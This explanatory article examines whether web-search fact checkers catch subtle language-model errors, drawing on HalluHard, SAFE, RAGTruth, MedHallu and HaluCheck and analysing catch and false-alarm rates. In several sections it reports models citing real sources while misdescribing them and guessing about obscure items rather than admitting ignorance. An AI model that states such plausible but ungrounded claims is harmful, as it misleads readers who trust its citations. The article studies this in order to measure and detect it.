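# Whether fact checking by web search catches the subtle errors of language models

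## What subtle errors are and how a search-based check works

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and some of what it writes is fluent, specific and false. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. One common remedy is a checker, a program that splits the model's answer into statements, searches the web for each one and returns a verdict on it. The part of the checker that reads the evidence and decides is called the judge. Much of the research on checkers concerns GPT-4-class models, which are about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023 and 2024. Newer research concerns their successors.

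Subtle errors are false claims close enough to the truth, or to a real source, that a quick look does not expose them. A wrong capital city, by contrast, can be caught with a single search. Researchers draw the line between subtle and obvious errors in somewhat different places.

### One wrong phrase about a real paper

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make ungrounded claims in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Its automatic judge flagged a sentence that is a good example of a subtle error. The sentence says that SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI published in 2024 to test how much models know, "gathers challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". It cites the right paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues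 (2024), and is correct except for the phrase "time-sensitive knowledge".

A quick search confirms the rest. In their abstract, Wei and colleagues describe the questions as short, fact-seeking and challenging, and their introduction lists topics from history to TV shows. The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), includes diversity and difficulty in a list near the top. The abstract contains nothing about time.

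The contradiction appears further into the paper, where Wei and colleagues require that "reference answers should not change over time". For example, a question about who Meredith's partner is in the series Grey's Anatomy had to specify Season 13, because a new season could change the answer. Writers also could not add "as of 2023" to a question. A second person then judged whether each answer would stay the same, and the team removed the questions that failed. The flagged sentence therefore describes SimpleQA as covering the kind of knowledge that its makers had filtered out.

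The outcome of a check depends on which few lines the search returns. The same rule appears on OpenAI's announcement page in the paragraph after the list, so a short excerpt can end just before it. Other excerpts could even seem to confirm the claim being checked. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, which a generous reader might take for time-sensitivity, and the phrase "fast-changing knowledge" appears in the paper, though in a sentence about a different benchmark, FreshQA. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, includes the rule in its summary of SimpleQA, and a search that returned that passage would have settled the matter.

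Fan and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim with a citation can go wrong. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist, or its details (author, year, page) are wrong. In a content failure, the source exists but does not contain what the claim attributes to it. The SimpleQA sentence has a correct reference but fails on content. Content failures were far more common in their tests. They guess that this is because many web pages repeat the titles of papers, while the fine detail usually appears only in the full text. They offer this to explain why models get details wrong, but it also affects the check, because a search engine has many pages that confirm the title and few that contain the detail.

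### From an answer to a verdict

The basic method has changed little since 2023. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, still describe it as decompose, search, verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) defines the steps formally. A decomposer turns each sentence of the answer into claims c₁, …, cₙ. A retrieval module fetches text excerpts Eᵢ for each claim cᵢ. A verifier reads cᵢ together with Eᵢ and returns a label yᵢ, "supported" or "not supported", and a last step combines the labels. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the process into claim extraction, evidence retrieval, and a verdict with its justification.

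The usual example is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which most work in the field still uses, according to Fan and colleagues. It first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements with one checkable fact each. The SimpleQA sentence would yield about four claims: that the questions seek facts, are challenging, cover diverse topics, and cover time-sensitive knowledge. The first three are true and the fourth is false, and the split lets a judge check the false claim separately.

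But splitting a sentence into claims can also lose the error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which concerns answers that a model draws from supplied documents, requires the splitter to preserve negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may" or "must", because a claim can change its meaning without them. Subtle errors are often in these details. A splitter that shortened the SimpleQA sentence to "SimpleQA covers diverse topics" would have deleted the mistake before any search began. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which concerns long research reports written by search agents, keeps the whole sentence as the unit, partly to avoid this kind of noise. Its judge then has to notice one false part in an otherwise true sentence.

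Next, each claim has to make sense by itself, with entities named and pronouns replaced. "They also cover time-sensitive knowledge" can't be checked until "they" becomes "the questions in SimpleQA". A missing qualifier can also cause errors. When Huang and colleagues rechecked an older test set, they found the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975, labeled "true". The Japanese company was established that year, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939, so the claim is at best misleading without the words "in Japan". Fan and colleagues gave up on isolated claims for computer code, because a checker that looks up a function alone will report it as "not found" even if the answer defines it a few lines earlier.

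SAFE searches one query at a time. A language model writes each query based on the claim and the results of earlier searches, and a service called Serper passes it to Google and returns the results. After five such steps, the model reasons over all the results and decides whether they support the claim. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, describe FacTool and Factcheck-GPT as writing several questions at once, so no query can draw on the results of an earlier one. Xie and colleagues let the model stop as soon as it is confident, even before the first search, and report that this cut the cost of searching by an average factor of 16.5 with no loss of performance. This saving matters in practice because SAFE makes about 107 search requests per answer, by Zheng and colleagues' count.

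Stopping early can let subtle errors through, because a model may accept a plausible claim from memory. Xie and colleagues saw unwarranted confidence in some cases and tried a rule that forces at least one search. The wording of the query matters too. A search for "SimpleQA benchmark" tends to return the list of the benchmark's virtues, whereas a search for "SimpleQA answers change over time" targets the doubtful phrase. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, the search uses the whole original claim, so when a sentence is three-quarters true, most of the search terms will match pages that agree with it.

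SAFE judges claims from snippets, the few lines of a page that a search engine shows in its results, and does not open the page itself. Fan and colleagues point out that this can cause errors in both directions. The judge may reject a true claim because the snippets leave out the supporting passage, perhaps one in a table or a footnote, or it may accept a false claim because an ambiguous phrase in a snippet seems to support it. In their example of a wrongly rejected claim, a model had cited a review article on leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for the claim that some of them contribute to a rare decay. The article does discuss this, but SAFE rejected the claim on the grounds that the snippets showed only a general review and that it had not retrieved the full text.

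Their own judge therefore fetches documents. It searches for up to five rounds with five results each, opens up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and picks out the passages most similar to the claim, up to roughly 1,500 words. This is much more text than a handful of snippets, but an error can still survive if the decisive sentence is not similar enough to the claim to be selected. FaStFact, a checker that *ElementCheck* (2026) uses for comparison, also works with larger pieces of documents because snippets are often not enough.

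The judge's decision depends on how strictly it reads. Fan and colleagues instruct their judge to answer "no" if the source supports a description only in part, and not to infer anything the source does not state. Some cases are still borderline. One legal answer cited a court opinion about the trademark "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns and double meanings in trademarks. The judge accepted the citation because the court had treated the phonetic spelling as descriptive. A human annotator rejected it because the court had ruled only on this name and stated no such general rule. Two annotators who checked more than 120 claims in ten answers to research questions agreed on content 92.5% of the time. Most of their disagreements arose when one insisted on the source's own terms and the other accepted a paraphrase. Any checker's measured error rate therefore depends partly on how strictly the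 annotators read.

Finally, the checker combines its verdicts on individual claims. It can report the share of claims that failed, as Fan and colleagues do, or it can fail a whole sentence or answer if any claim in it fails. When Huang and colleagues turn SAFE's verdicts on atomic claims into verdicts on sentences, one unsupported claim makes the sentence unsupported. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, one unfaithful claim flags the entire answer. This stricter rule suits subtle errors, which are usually alone in an otherwise correct passage, but it also produces many more false alarms.

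### Unsupported, refuted, planted

"Not supported" can mean either that sources contradict a claim or that the evidence doesn't settle it. Huang and colleagues start with three labels. A sentence is supported if at least one source backs each of its factual claims and no equally credible source contradicts any of them. It is contradictory (other authors write "refuted") if a reliable source contradicts some part and nothing equally strong supports that part. It is inconclusive if evidence is missing, weak or in unresolved conflict. For scoring, they merge the last two labels into "unsupported".

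The SimpleQA claim is refuted if the judge has the passage with the rule about stable answers. A judge with only the abstract would find it inconclusive. After the merger, both verdicts become "unsupported" and count as catches, even though in the second case the checker has found nothing wrong and would also have flagged a correct detail from the same page. This matters because, as Huang and colleagues observe, checkers that rely on snippets often default to "unsupported" when retrieval fails. Some checkers abstain in such cases with a separate verdict, "not enough information", which is more useful to a reader than a flag that may mean either that the claim is wrong or that the checker lacked evidence.

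Test sets also differ in how they treat partially supported claims. Xie and colleagues reduce four human labels to two by counting "partially supported" claims as true and "refuted" ones as false, and leaving out "not supported" ones. If an annotator called the SimpleQA sentence partially supported, it would count as true under this scheme, but it is a hallucination under the rules of Fan and colleagues. Scores from the two schemes therefore measure different abilities, and leaving out claims without clear evidence probably makes a test easier.

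Errors can also be divided into natural ones, which a model made unprompted in an ordinary answer, and planted ones, which researchers put into a correct text so that their place and nature are known. Huang and colleagues use both. They altered sentences from real reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, misattributing a citation or dropping a qualifier. They then only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is far less work than researching a claim from scratch. Their test set of 621 claims contains 120 planted errors. Of the other 501 claims, 27.0%, or about 135, are unsupported as the models wrote them.

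When researchers plant errors in a text, they know exactly where the errors are, but their choices reflect their own idea of what models get wrong. Natural errors are ones that models actually made, but someone has to find them first, so the subtlest are the most likely to be missing from the answer key. The 27.0% rate also doesn't apply to research reports in general, because Huang and colleagues deliberately picked important claims and claims that an automatic tool had already marked as doubtful.

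### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a checker performs. The catch rate r is the share of false claims that it flags, and the false alarm rate f is the share of true claims that it flags. Both are needed because a checker can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging every claim. Papers often report them under other names. The "False Support Rate" of Zheng and colleagues is the share of unsupported claims that a checker labels as supported, which is 1 − r, and recall on true claims is 1 − f.

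What a reader wants to know is something else again: how far to trust a claim that has passed. That depends on a third number, e, the share of false claims in the text before the check. Of all claims, a fraction e(1 − r) are false and pass, and a fraction (1 − e)(1 − f) are true and pass. The share of false claims among those that pass is therefore

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 5% of claims are false (e), and that the checker flags 80% of the false claims (r) and 10% of the true ones (f). The 5% is the low end of the 5–10% that Xie and colleagues cite for answers by GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to questions of world knowledge; the other two are round numbers for illustration. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and the checker flags 40 of these and passes 10. Of the 950 true claims, it flags 95 and passes 855. So 865 claims pass, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are false. Of the 135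 claims it flags, 95, or about 70%, are true.

The results depend a lot on the inputs. In the table below, the false alarm rate stays at 10%. The higher value of e is about what Fan and colleagues measured on their hard questions for the best model with web search, and a catch rate of 40% represents a checker that misses most errors.

| False claims before the check (e) | Catch rate (r) | False among passed claims | False among flagged claims |
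|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 30% | 80% | 8.7% | 77% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 63% |

When a text contains few errors, a claim that passes the check is probably true with almost any checker, because most of the claims were true to begin with. Warnings are less reliable, and their accuracy depends heavily on f. In one test by Xie and colleagues with GPT-4o as the judge, recall was 79% on both false and true claims, so r was 79% and f was 21%. At e = 5%, only about one warning in six would be correct.

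False alarms also accumulate over a long answer. If a checker has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, independently of the others, then an answer of 20 true claims has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting no flags. Under the rule that one flagged claim fails the whole answer, 88% of such answers would fail.

Zheng and colleagues consider a missed error more serious than a false alarm, because unsupported content then passes as fact. But they trained their checker on corrections of both mistakes, so that it could not improve its catch rate by calling more claims unsupported. How the two mistakes compare depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve if a person rechecks the source, but the text loses a true statement if software deletes the flagged sentence.

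A single catch rate also averages over errors of very different difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 50 false claims are gross and half are subtle, and that the checker catches 95% of the gross ones and 65% of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate is still 80%, and 10 false claims still pass, but nearly nine of those 10 are subtle, compared with half of the false claims before the check. The errors left in a checked text are then mostly the ones a reader is least likely to notice, and a catch rate from a test with mainly gross errors would overstate how well the checker catches them.

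## How often current models state plausible things that are wrong

How much a reader can trust a claim that has passed a check depends on e, the share of the text's claims that were false before the check. For models with web search, measurements of e range from about 1% on some benchmarks to about 30% or more on others. The high figures come from HalluHard, the February 2026 benchmark in which Fan and colleagues' judge flagged the sentence about SimpleQA.

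### How HalluHard works

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 200 about programming and 750 about legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues chose them to be hard for current models. One question asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that implement a gossip protocol, a method for keeping a cluster of computers in sync. A second language model plays the user. After each of the first two answers, it reads the conversation so far and asks a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

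Models have to cite their sources as they write. The instructions for legal questions require a citation to the exact page or passage at the end of every sentence that relies on an outside source. Another model then extracts the claims that attribute something to a cited source. It skips sources that the answer only lists and expressions of doubt, so a model isn't penalized for writing that it can't confirm what a court held. False statements without a citation aren't counted either.

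The judge reads full texts as well as snippets, and gives two verdicts on each claim, one on the reference and one on the content. The reference passes only if every detail in it matches a real record. A citation of Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), would fail if the year, volume or page were wrong. The content passes only if the source supports the whole description. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it fails on either, and divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number the judge could verify.

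To save money, they used 100 opening questions in each of the three domains with citations and drew five claims at random from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each domain. For programming, they used all 200 conversations, or 600 answers, and a simpler judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, which read each answer whole and failed it if it contained even one invented package, import or function call. The average rates therefore combine shares of claims in three domains with a share of answers in the fourth.

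### The rates with and without search

The table covers some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. It gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated or, for programming, the percentage of answers that failed. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Average | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
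| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |

The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often* reported that, at best, models hallucinated in "about 30 percent of cases". Outside programming, each case is a single claim, and an answer contains many claims. Two annotators checked ten answers, which contained about twelve claims each. At a rate of 29.6%, three or four of those twelve claims would be ungrounded, and answers with no ungrounded claims would be rare.

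Search helped most in research and medicine, where the error rate for Opus 4.5 fell by more than half. But with search, the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and the rate for Opus 4.5 in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance with samples of this size. Still, web access doesn't guarantee fewer errors, even for a model that gains a lot from it in other fields.

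These rates are for models released between August and December 2025. Within each family, newer and larger models did better. The average rate was 85.1% for the smallest version of GPT-5, 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the standard one. GPT-5.2, released four months later, scored 13 points lower than standard GPT-5. If that trend has continued, models released in 2026 should have lower rates, though another 13-point drop would still leave a substantial rate.

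More reasoning is a less dependable way to reduce errors. In law, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason longer also write longer and more detailed answers. GPT-5.2, for example, cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at the high setting. Adding details gives a model more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

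Errors also became more frequent as conversations went on, except in programming. A model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next one, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on its earlier mistakes. Of the 166 wrong references that GPT-5.2 gave in the first turn on research questions, 34 reappeared in later turns, compared with 10 of 256 for Opus 4.5. Repeated references can therefore explain only part of the increase, and the rest may come from follow-up questions about finer details. Programming conversations instead moved from broad requests like "build this" to narrower ones like "fix this function", which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

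### Real sources, wrong descriptions

For a reader who checks citations, the kind of failure is more informative than the average rate. Reference failures are often easy to expose, because a search for a paper that does not exist usually finds nothing. Content failures take longer to expose, because the paper exists and someone has to read it. Fan and colleagues report the two separately for research questions, and search affected them very differently.

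| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Correct reference, failed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference or its content fails. For research questions, subtracting the rate of reference failures from the total rate therefore leaves the share of claims that correctly cite a real source but misdescribe it. This assumes that the separate rates and the total cover the same claims, as their close fit suggests.

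For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of all claims that cited a real source but described it wrongly hardly changed, at 47.2% without search and 46.2% with it. Nearly all of the improvement in its total error rate came from fewer wrong references. For some claims, the model probably invented a source without search, and with search found a real one but still described it wrongly. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that described the source wrongly fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

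With search, both models made fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors were hard to spot. Claims with a correct reference made up 63% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucinations without search and 88% with it. For Opus 4.5, the share rose from 54% to 76%. A reader who only confirms that each source exists will therefore catch a smaller share of the errors when the model has used search. Checking the text afterwards has the same side effect if the check catches gross errors better than subtle ones.

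Fan and colleagues attribute much of this to the models' inability to open PDF files from the links their searches returned, since many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may have only the title, the abstract and a few lines from a results page, and has to fill in the rest. The judge can open PDFs, so it can compare the claim with a passage that the model did not have. This fits their general explanation for content failures, which is that titles appear on web pages far more often than details. The pattern is the same in programming, where invented function calls outnumbered invented imports and installation steps. Package names are more widely repeated than the behavior of their functions.

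Opus 4.5's lower error rate may also partly reflect its choice of easier sources. Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to describe correctly because they open as ordinary web pages and state their facts plainly. A researcher who needs the primary literature would therefore not get the full benefit of the lower rate.

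Better access to PDFs would probably not remove most content failures, because models also score poorly when they are given the text. The Grounding part of FACTS, a benchmark that Google released in December 2025, tests whether a model's answer stays within a document it has been given. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on this part, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Not every lost point is necessarily a false statement, because an answer can fail for other reasons, such as missing what the user asked for.

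### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science to test when a model guesses and when it admits that it does not know. In art and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for made-up ones, so the two could be compared directly. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations, and the obscure artworks were by lesser-known artists who had shown them in local galleries. One question asked for the DOI, the permanent identifier, of a paper on blood plasma donors that had been cited six times. Another asked who wrote a made-up paper called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials".

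The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The field made little difference. *HalluLens* had already reported that models can often recognize that something does not exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles appear in the training data just enough to make the model guess, while invented titles do not appear at all. Training can also reward guessing, because a guess is sometimes right.

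Models seem to be most cautious where a search would have exposed their errors anyway, which is awkward for anyone who relies on search to catch them. An invented paper is the easiest case for a checker, because no record matches it. An obscure paper has a record, but the page often lists little more than the title and authors, so the search confirms that the paper exists without settling the doubtful detail.

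The programming results show the same pattern. GPT-5 failed in 28.7% of conversation turns that involved Python, by far the most widely used of the four languages tested, and in 62.0% of those that involved Elixir. Reasoning helps some models detect gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5.2 declined more of the short questions with reasoning, especially those about obscure items, but the DeepSeek models declined fewer. All models declined far more often on short questions than in long answers, where a doubtful detail is one among many and the model can continue without declining.

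### How far to trust the rates

HalluHard's questions are deliberately harder than most of what people ask, so none of these rates is an estimate for ordinary use. The rates also include more than false claims. A claim fails if the cited source does not support it, even if the claim is true and another source would support it. A reference that is too vague to find also fails. Some of the 30% for Opus 4.5 with search must therefore be true claims with poor citations. A poor citation is still a defect for a reader who wants to rely on it, but including these claims makes 30% too high as a value for e, the share of false claims.

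The strict rule on references, which counts even a wrong page number in an otherwise accurate legal citation as a hallucination, looks harsh but has a limited effect. With search, reference failures of every kind affected only 6.4% and 7.0% of the claims on research questions, so trivial errors can account for no more than that. The strict rule on content matters much more, because a description that the source supports only in part gets the same "no" as a fabrication.

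Fan and colleagues drew five claims from each answer because a model can otherwise improve its accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims. A fixed sample makes the number of claims checked more comparable across models, but not their difficulty, so a model that says only general things about its sources would still do well. An answer with thirty claims also counts no more than an answer with five, although its reader meets six times as many errors at the same error rate.

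The judge is the largest source of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues compared the judge, SAFE, and an OpenAI model that searches the web by itself against the labels that the two annotators agreed on for the ten answers.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
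| OpenAI model with web search, with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three automatic judges did very well on references, but on content they all fell short of the agreement between the two people. HalluHard's judge came closest, but on about 120 claims it led SAFE by 6.1 points, or roughly seven claims, and the OpenAI model by about four. This order is plausible, since a judge that reads more of the source should do better, but the sample is too small to establish it firmly.

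Agreement can also make a judge look better than it is when most claims have the same label. Opus 4.5 without search had content failures in 83.9% of its claims on research questions, so a judge that rejected all of those claims without reading them would be right 83.9% of the time. That is higher than SAFE's score in the table.

The 12.1% disagreement on content allows a rough bound on the error in the rates. With search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims failed on content. If the same disagreement rate holds for those claims, the true failure rate would be about 17% if every disagreement were a false alarm, and about 42% if every one were a missed failure. The true rate is presumably between the two, because a judge makes both mistakes, and even the lower bound is far above 1%.

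A bias in one direction could still distort the comparison between models. If the judge tends to reject claims when it cannot read the full text, for example because of a paywall, a model that cites research papers will look worse than one that cites encyclopedias. Part of the gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and Opus 4.5 would then come from the judge's bias. The difference between content and reference failures is more reliable. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the content failure rate is 45 percentage points higher than the reference failure rate, far more than a disagreement rate of 12.1% could produce.

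### Benchmarks on which search leaves little error

GPT-5 with web search does much better on SimpleQA, where it answers about 95% of the questions correctly. On LongFact, a set of prompts released with SAFE in 2024 that ask for long answers about a given subject, GPT-5 with search gets only about 1% of its claims wrong. These results seem to contradict the 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on HalluHard, since that model is newer and has the same access to the web.

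The tests pose different tasks, however. SimpleQA contains only questions with one short, stable answer. These are hard to answer from memory, but each specifies the fact to find, so a model can turn the question into a search query and copy the answer from a page. For a research question in HalluHard, the model has to decide which details to mention, without being told which of them need looking up.

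In LongFact the model also decides what to say, but the subjects are mostly well documented, so it can fill a long answer with facts that appear on hundreds of pages. The standard of proof is also lower, because SAFE accepts a claim if anything in its search results supports it, while HalluHard's judge checks whether the one source the model named supports the claim in full. A true sentence about a famous building would easily pass SAFE's test but fail HalluHard's if the model cited the wrong book for it.

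On the part of FACTS that gives models a search tool, Hacks/Hackers lists accuracies of 83.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.7% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models missed between 16% and 27% of the questions, much more than on SimpleQA but less than Opus 4.5 missed on HalluHard. The misses may again include questions a model declined to answer, so a miss is not necessarily a false statement.

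That distinction probably explains an odd result in the part of FACTS where models answer from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Opus 4.5 only 30.6%, although their error rates on HalluHard without search were almost the same, at 61.9% and 60.0%. If Opus 4.5 often declines to answer when it is unsure, that lowers its FACTS score, because only correct answers earn points, but doesn't raise its HalluHard error rate, because admitting doubt isn't counted as an error. Subtracting an accuracy score from 100 therefore doesn't give the rate of false claims.

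Both pictures can be true because most texts mix easy and hard claims. Suppose the error rate is 1% for widely documented facts and 30% for details that appear only in a specialized source. If a tenth of the claims in a text are such details, 3.9% of all its claims will be wrong, and about three-quarters of the errors will be in those details. In a literature review where half of the claims are details from papers, 15.5% of the claims would be wrong.

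## Experiments with planted errors: what makes an error hard to detect

Researchers usually study which errors escape detection by planting errors and counting how many a model finds. Most of these experiments test a detector, a language model that looks for errors using its memory or a supplied source, without searching the web. They show more about which errors are hard to notice than about how much search helps, though two of them also tested search.

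### What counts as subtle

The simplest definition of a subtle error is a small change to a correct text. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, use this definition for HaluCheck, a test set with three degrees of error. An obvious error inserts an unrelated name or changes a number by a large amount. A moderate error replaces a detail with another of the same category. A subtle error swaps closely related names, shifts a date slightly or adds a believable detail. In a passage about the song "There! I've Said It Again", for example, 1941 became 1942 and 29 weeks became 28.

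*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors by meaning instead. A conflict with the source is evident if a reader can verify it without much context, and subtle if it alters what the source meant. Wrong numbers are evident under this rule. For example, the annotators marked a conflict as evident when an answer gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the time for the best 3D ultrasound pictures and the source gave 24 to 30. In a subtle conflict, an answer changed a ban on "disparaging" trademarks to a ban on "disqualified" ones.

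The two definitions differ on numbers because Niu and colleagues' annotators had the source next to the answer, which makes a wrong number easy to see. Without the source, 1942 looks as plausible as 1941. In a search-based check, small changes are therefore hardest to detect before the search has returned the right passage, and shifts of meaning can remain hard to detect afterwards.

Other researchers call an error subtle if people or models tend to miss it. Whether an error is subtle then depends on who is checking. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted errors in medical answers, and GPT-4 detected them about as well as laypeople did and less well than experts.

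In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three models to grade how hard false answers are to detect. Their test set has 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct and a false answer. They showed both answers to GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B and asked which was more accurate. A false answer is graded hard if all three models chose it, medium if two did, and easy if only one did.

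This is a sensible way to collect difficult test items, but the grade cannot explain why detectors miss them, because "hard" just means that detectors were fooled. Pandit and colleagues also included the three grading models among the fourteen they then tested. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed errors and false alarms. In the last two columns, the detector also had the passage on which the correct answer was based.

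| Detector | Set the grades | Easy | Hard | Easy, with passage | Hard, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | yes | 0.783 | 0.446 | 0.914 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 0.733 | 0.402 | 0.923 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.947 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.679 | 0.372 | 0.880 | 0.722 |

Without the passage, the three grading models scored on average 0.34 lower on hard answers than on easy ones, and the other eleven models scored 0.20 lower. The grading probably explains some of the larger drop, since a model tends to fail again where it failed before. But the other models also did worse on the hard answers, so something about those answers must make them difficult. To find out what, a researcher needs a feature that does not depend on any detector's verdict.

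Pandit and colleagues tested whether false answers are harder to detect when they are closer to the correct answer. They generated 50 false answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the groups with the correct answer. Groups that fooled the detectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.696 for the rest. They also shared more words with it. These differences are statistically significant but small, so closeness alone is a poor guide to which answers will fool a detector. Cosine similarity can also miss important differences, because two prescriptions that differ only in the dose are almost identical in wording.

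### Errors that stay hard with the source at hand

At best, a search supplies the passage that settles a claim. RAGTruth and part of the MedHallu experiment give the detector the relevant text from the start, so they test how well it detects errors once it has that text.

RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues, contains 17,790 answers that six models, including GPT-4, wrote from supplied passages, news articles or business records, so its errors are natural rather than planted. Annotators marked 14,289 stretches of text that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. GPT-4 Turbo, given the source and the answer, flagged 97.9% of the answers that contained errors, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged contained any. When it had to mark the exact words, it found 60.9% of the erroneous text, and most of the text it marked contained no error. Detectors found evident errors more reliably than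 subtle ones, even when given the source.

Those scores are for models from 2023, and there is little newer evidence on whether the gap has closed. Researchers still use RAGTruth, which *CORTEX* (2026) describes as the only known public test set of its kind with human labels detailed enough to score detection word by word. But they don't always separate evident errors from subtle ones. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, merges all four of RAGTruth's error types into one label for the whole answer.

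In MedHallu, giving models the right passage raised their scores on hard answers, from 0.625 to 0.811 for GPT-4o and from 0.412 to 0.716 on average for the nine other general-purpose models. The gap between easy and hard answers narrowed but did not close, so even with a perfect search, these models would still have made more mistakes on hard answers than on easy ones.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) reused MedHallu's grades to test rubrics, which are checklists that a model follows when it scores an answer. Rubrics that named specific medical facts separated correct answers from hard false ones with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the items that checked specific facts, the score fell to 0.662. Detection evidently improves when the model is told which facts to check, but someone reading an unfamiliar text usually does not have that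 information.

MedHallu has a weakness as a test of fact checking, because many of its false answers may contain no false claim. About 76% of them are based on a misreading of the question. In Pandit and colleagues' example, the question is whether high doses of vitamin C improve survival in sepsis, and the answer describes vitamin C as a water-soluble vitamin with a role in immune function. A checker that looked up each statement in this answer would correctly find them all true. MedHallu's scores therefore partly measure whether a model notices that an answer doesn't address the question.

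### Three degrees of error in HaluCheck

HaluCheck focuses on false facts. It has over 42,000 pairs of correct and falsified material in Chinese and English. About 27,000 pairs are based on Wikipedia passages or sets of factual questions, and about 15,000 are records of AI agents at work. The other 1,000 items describe things that do not exist.

Before planting errors, Qiu and colleagues measured what models get wrong in their own writing. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates, and names of people and artifacts were also often wrong. They derived three error patterns from these results. Misattribution gives one person, organization or place a fact that belongs to another. Numerical deviation changes a number, date or ratio. Invented detail adds something plausible that doesn't exist.

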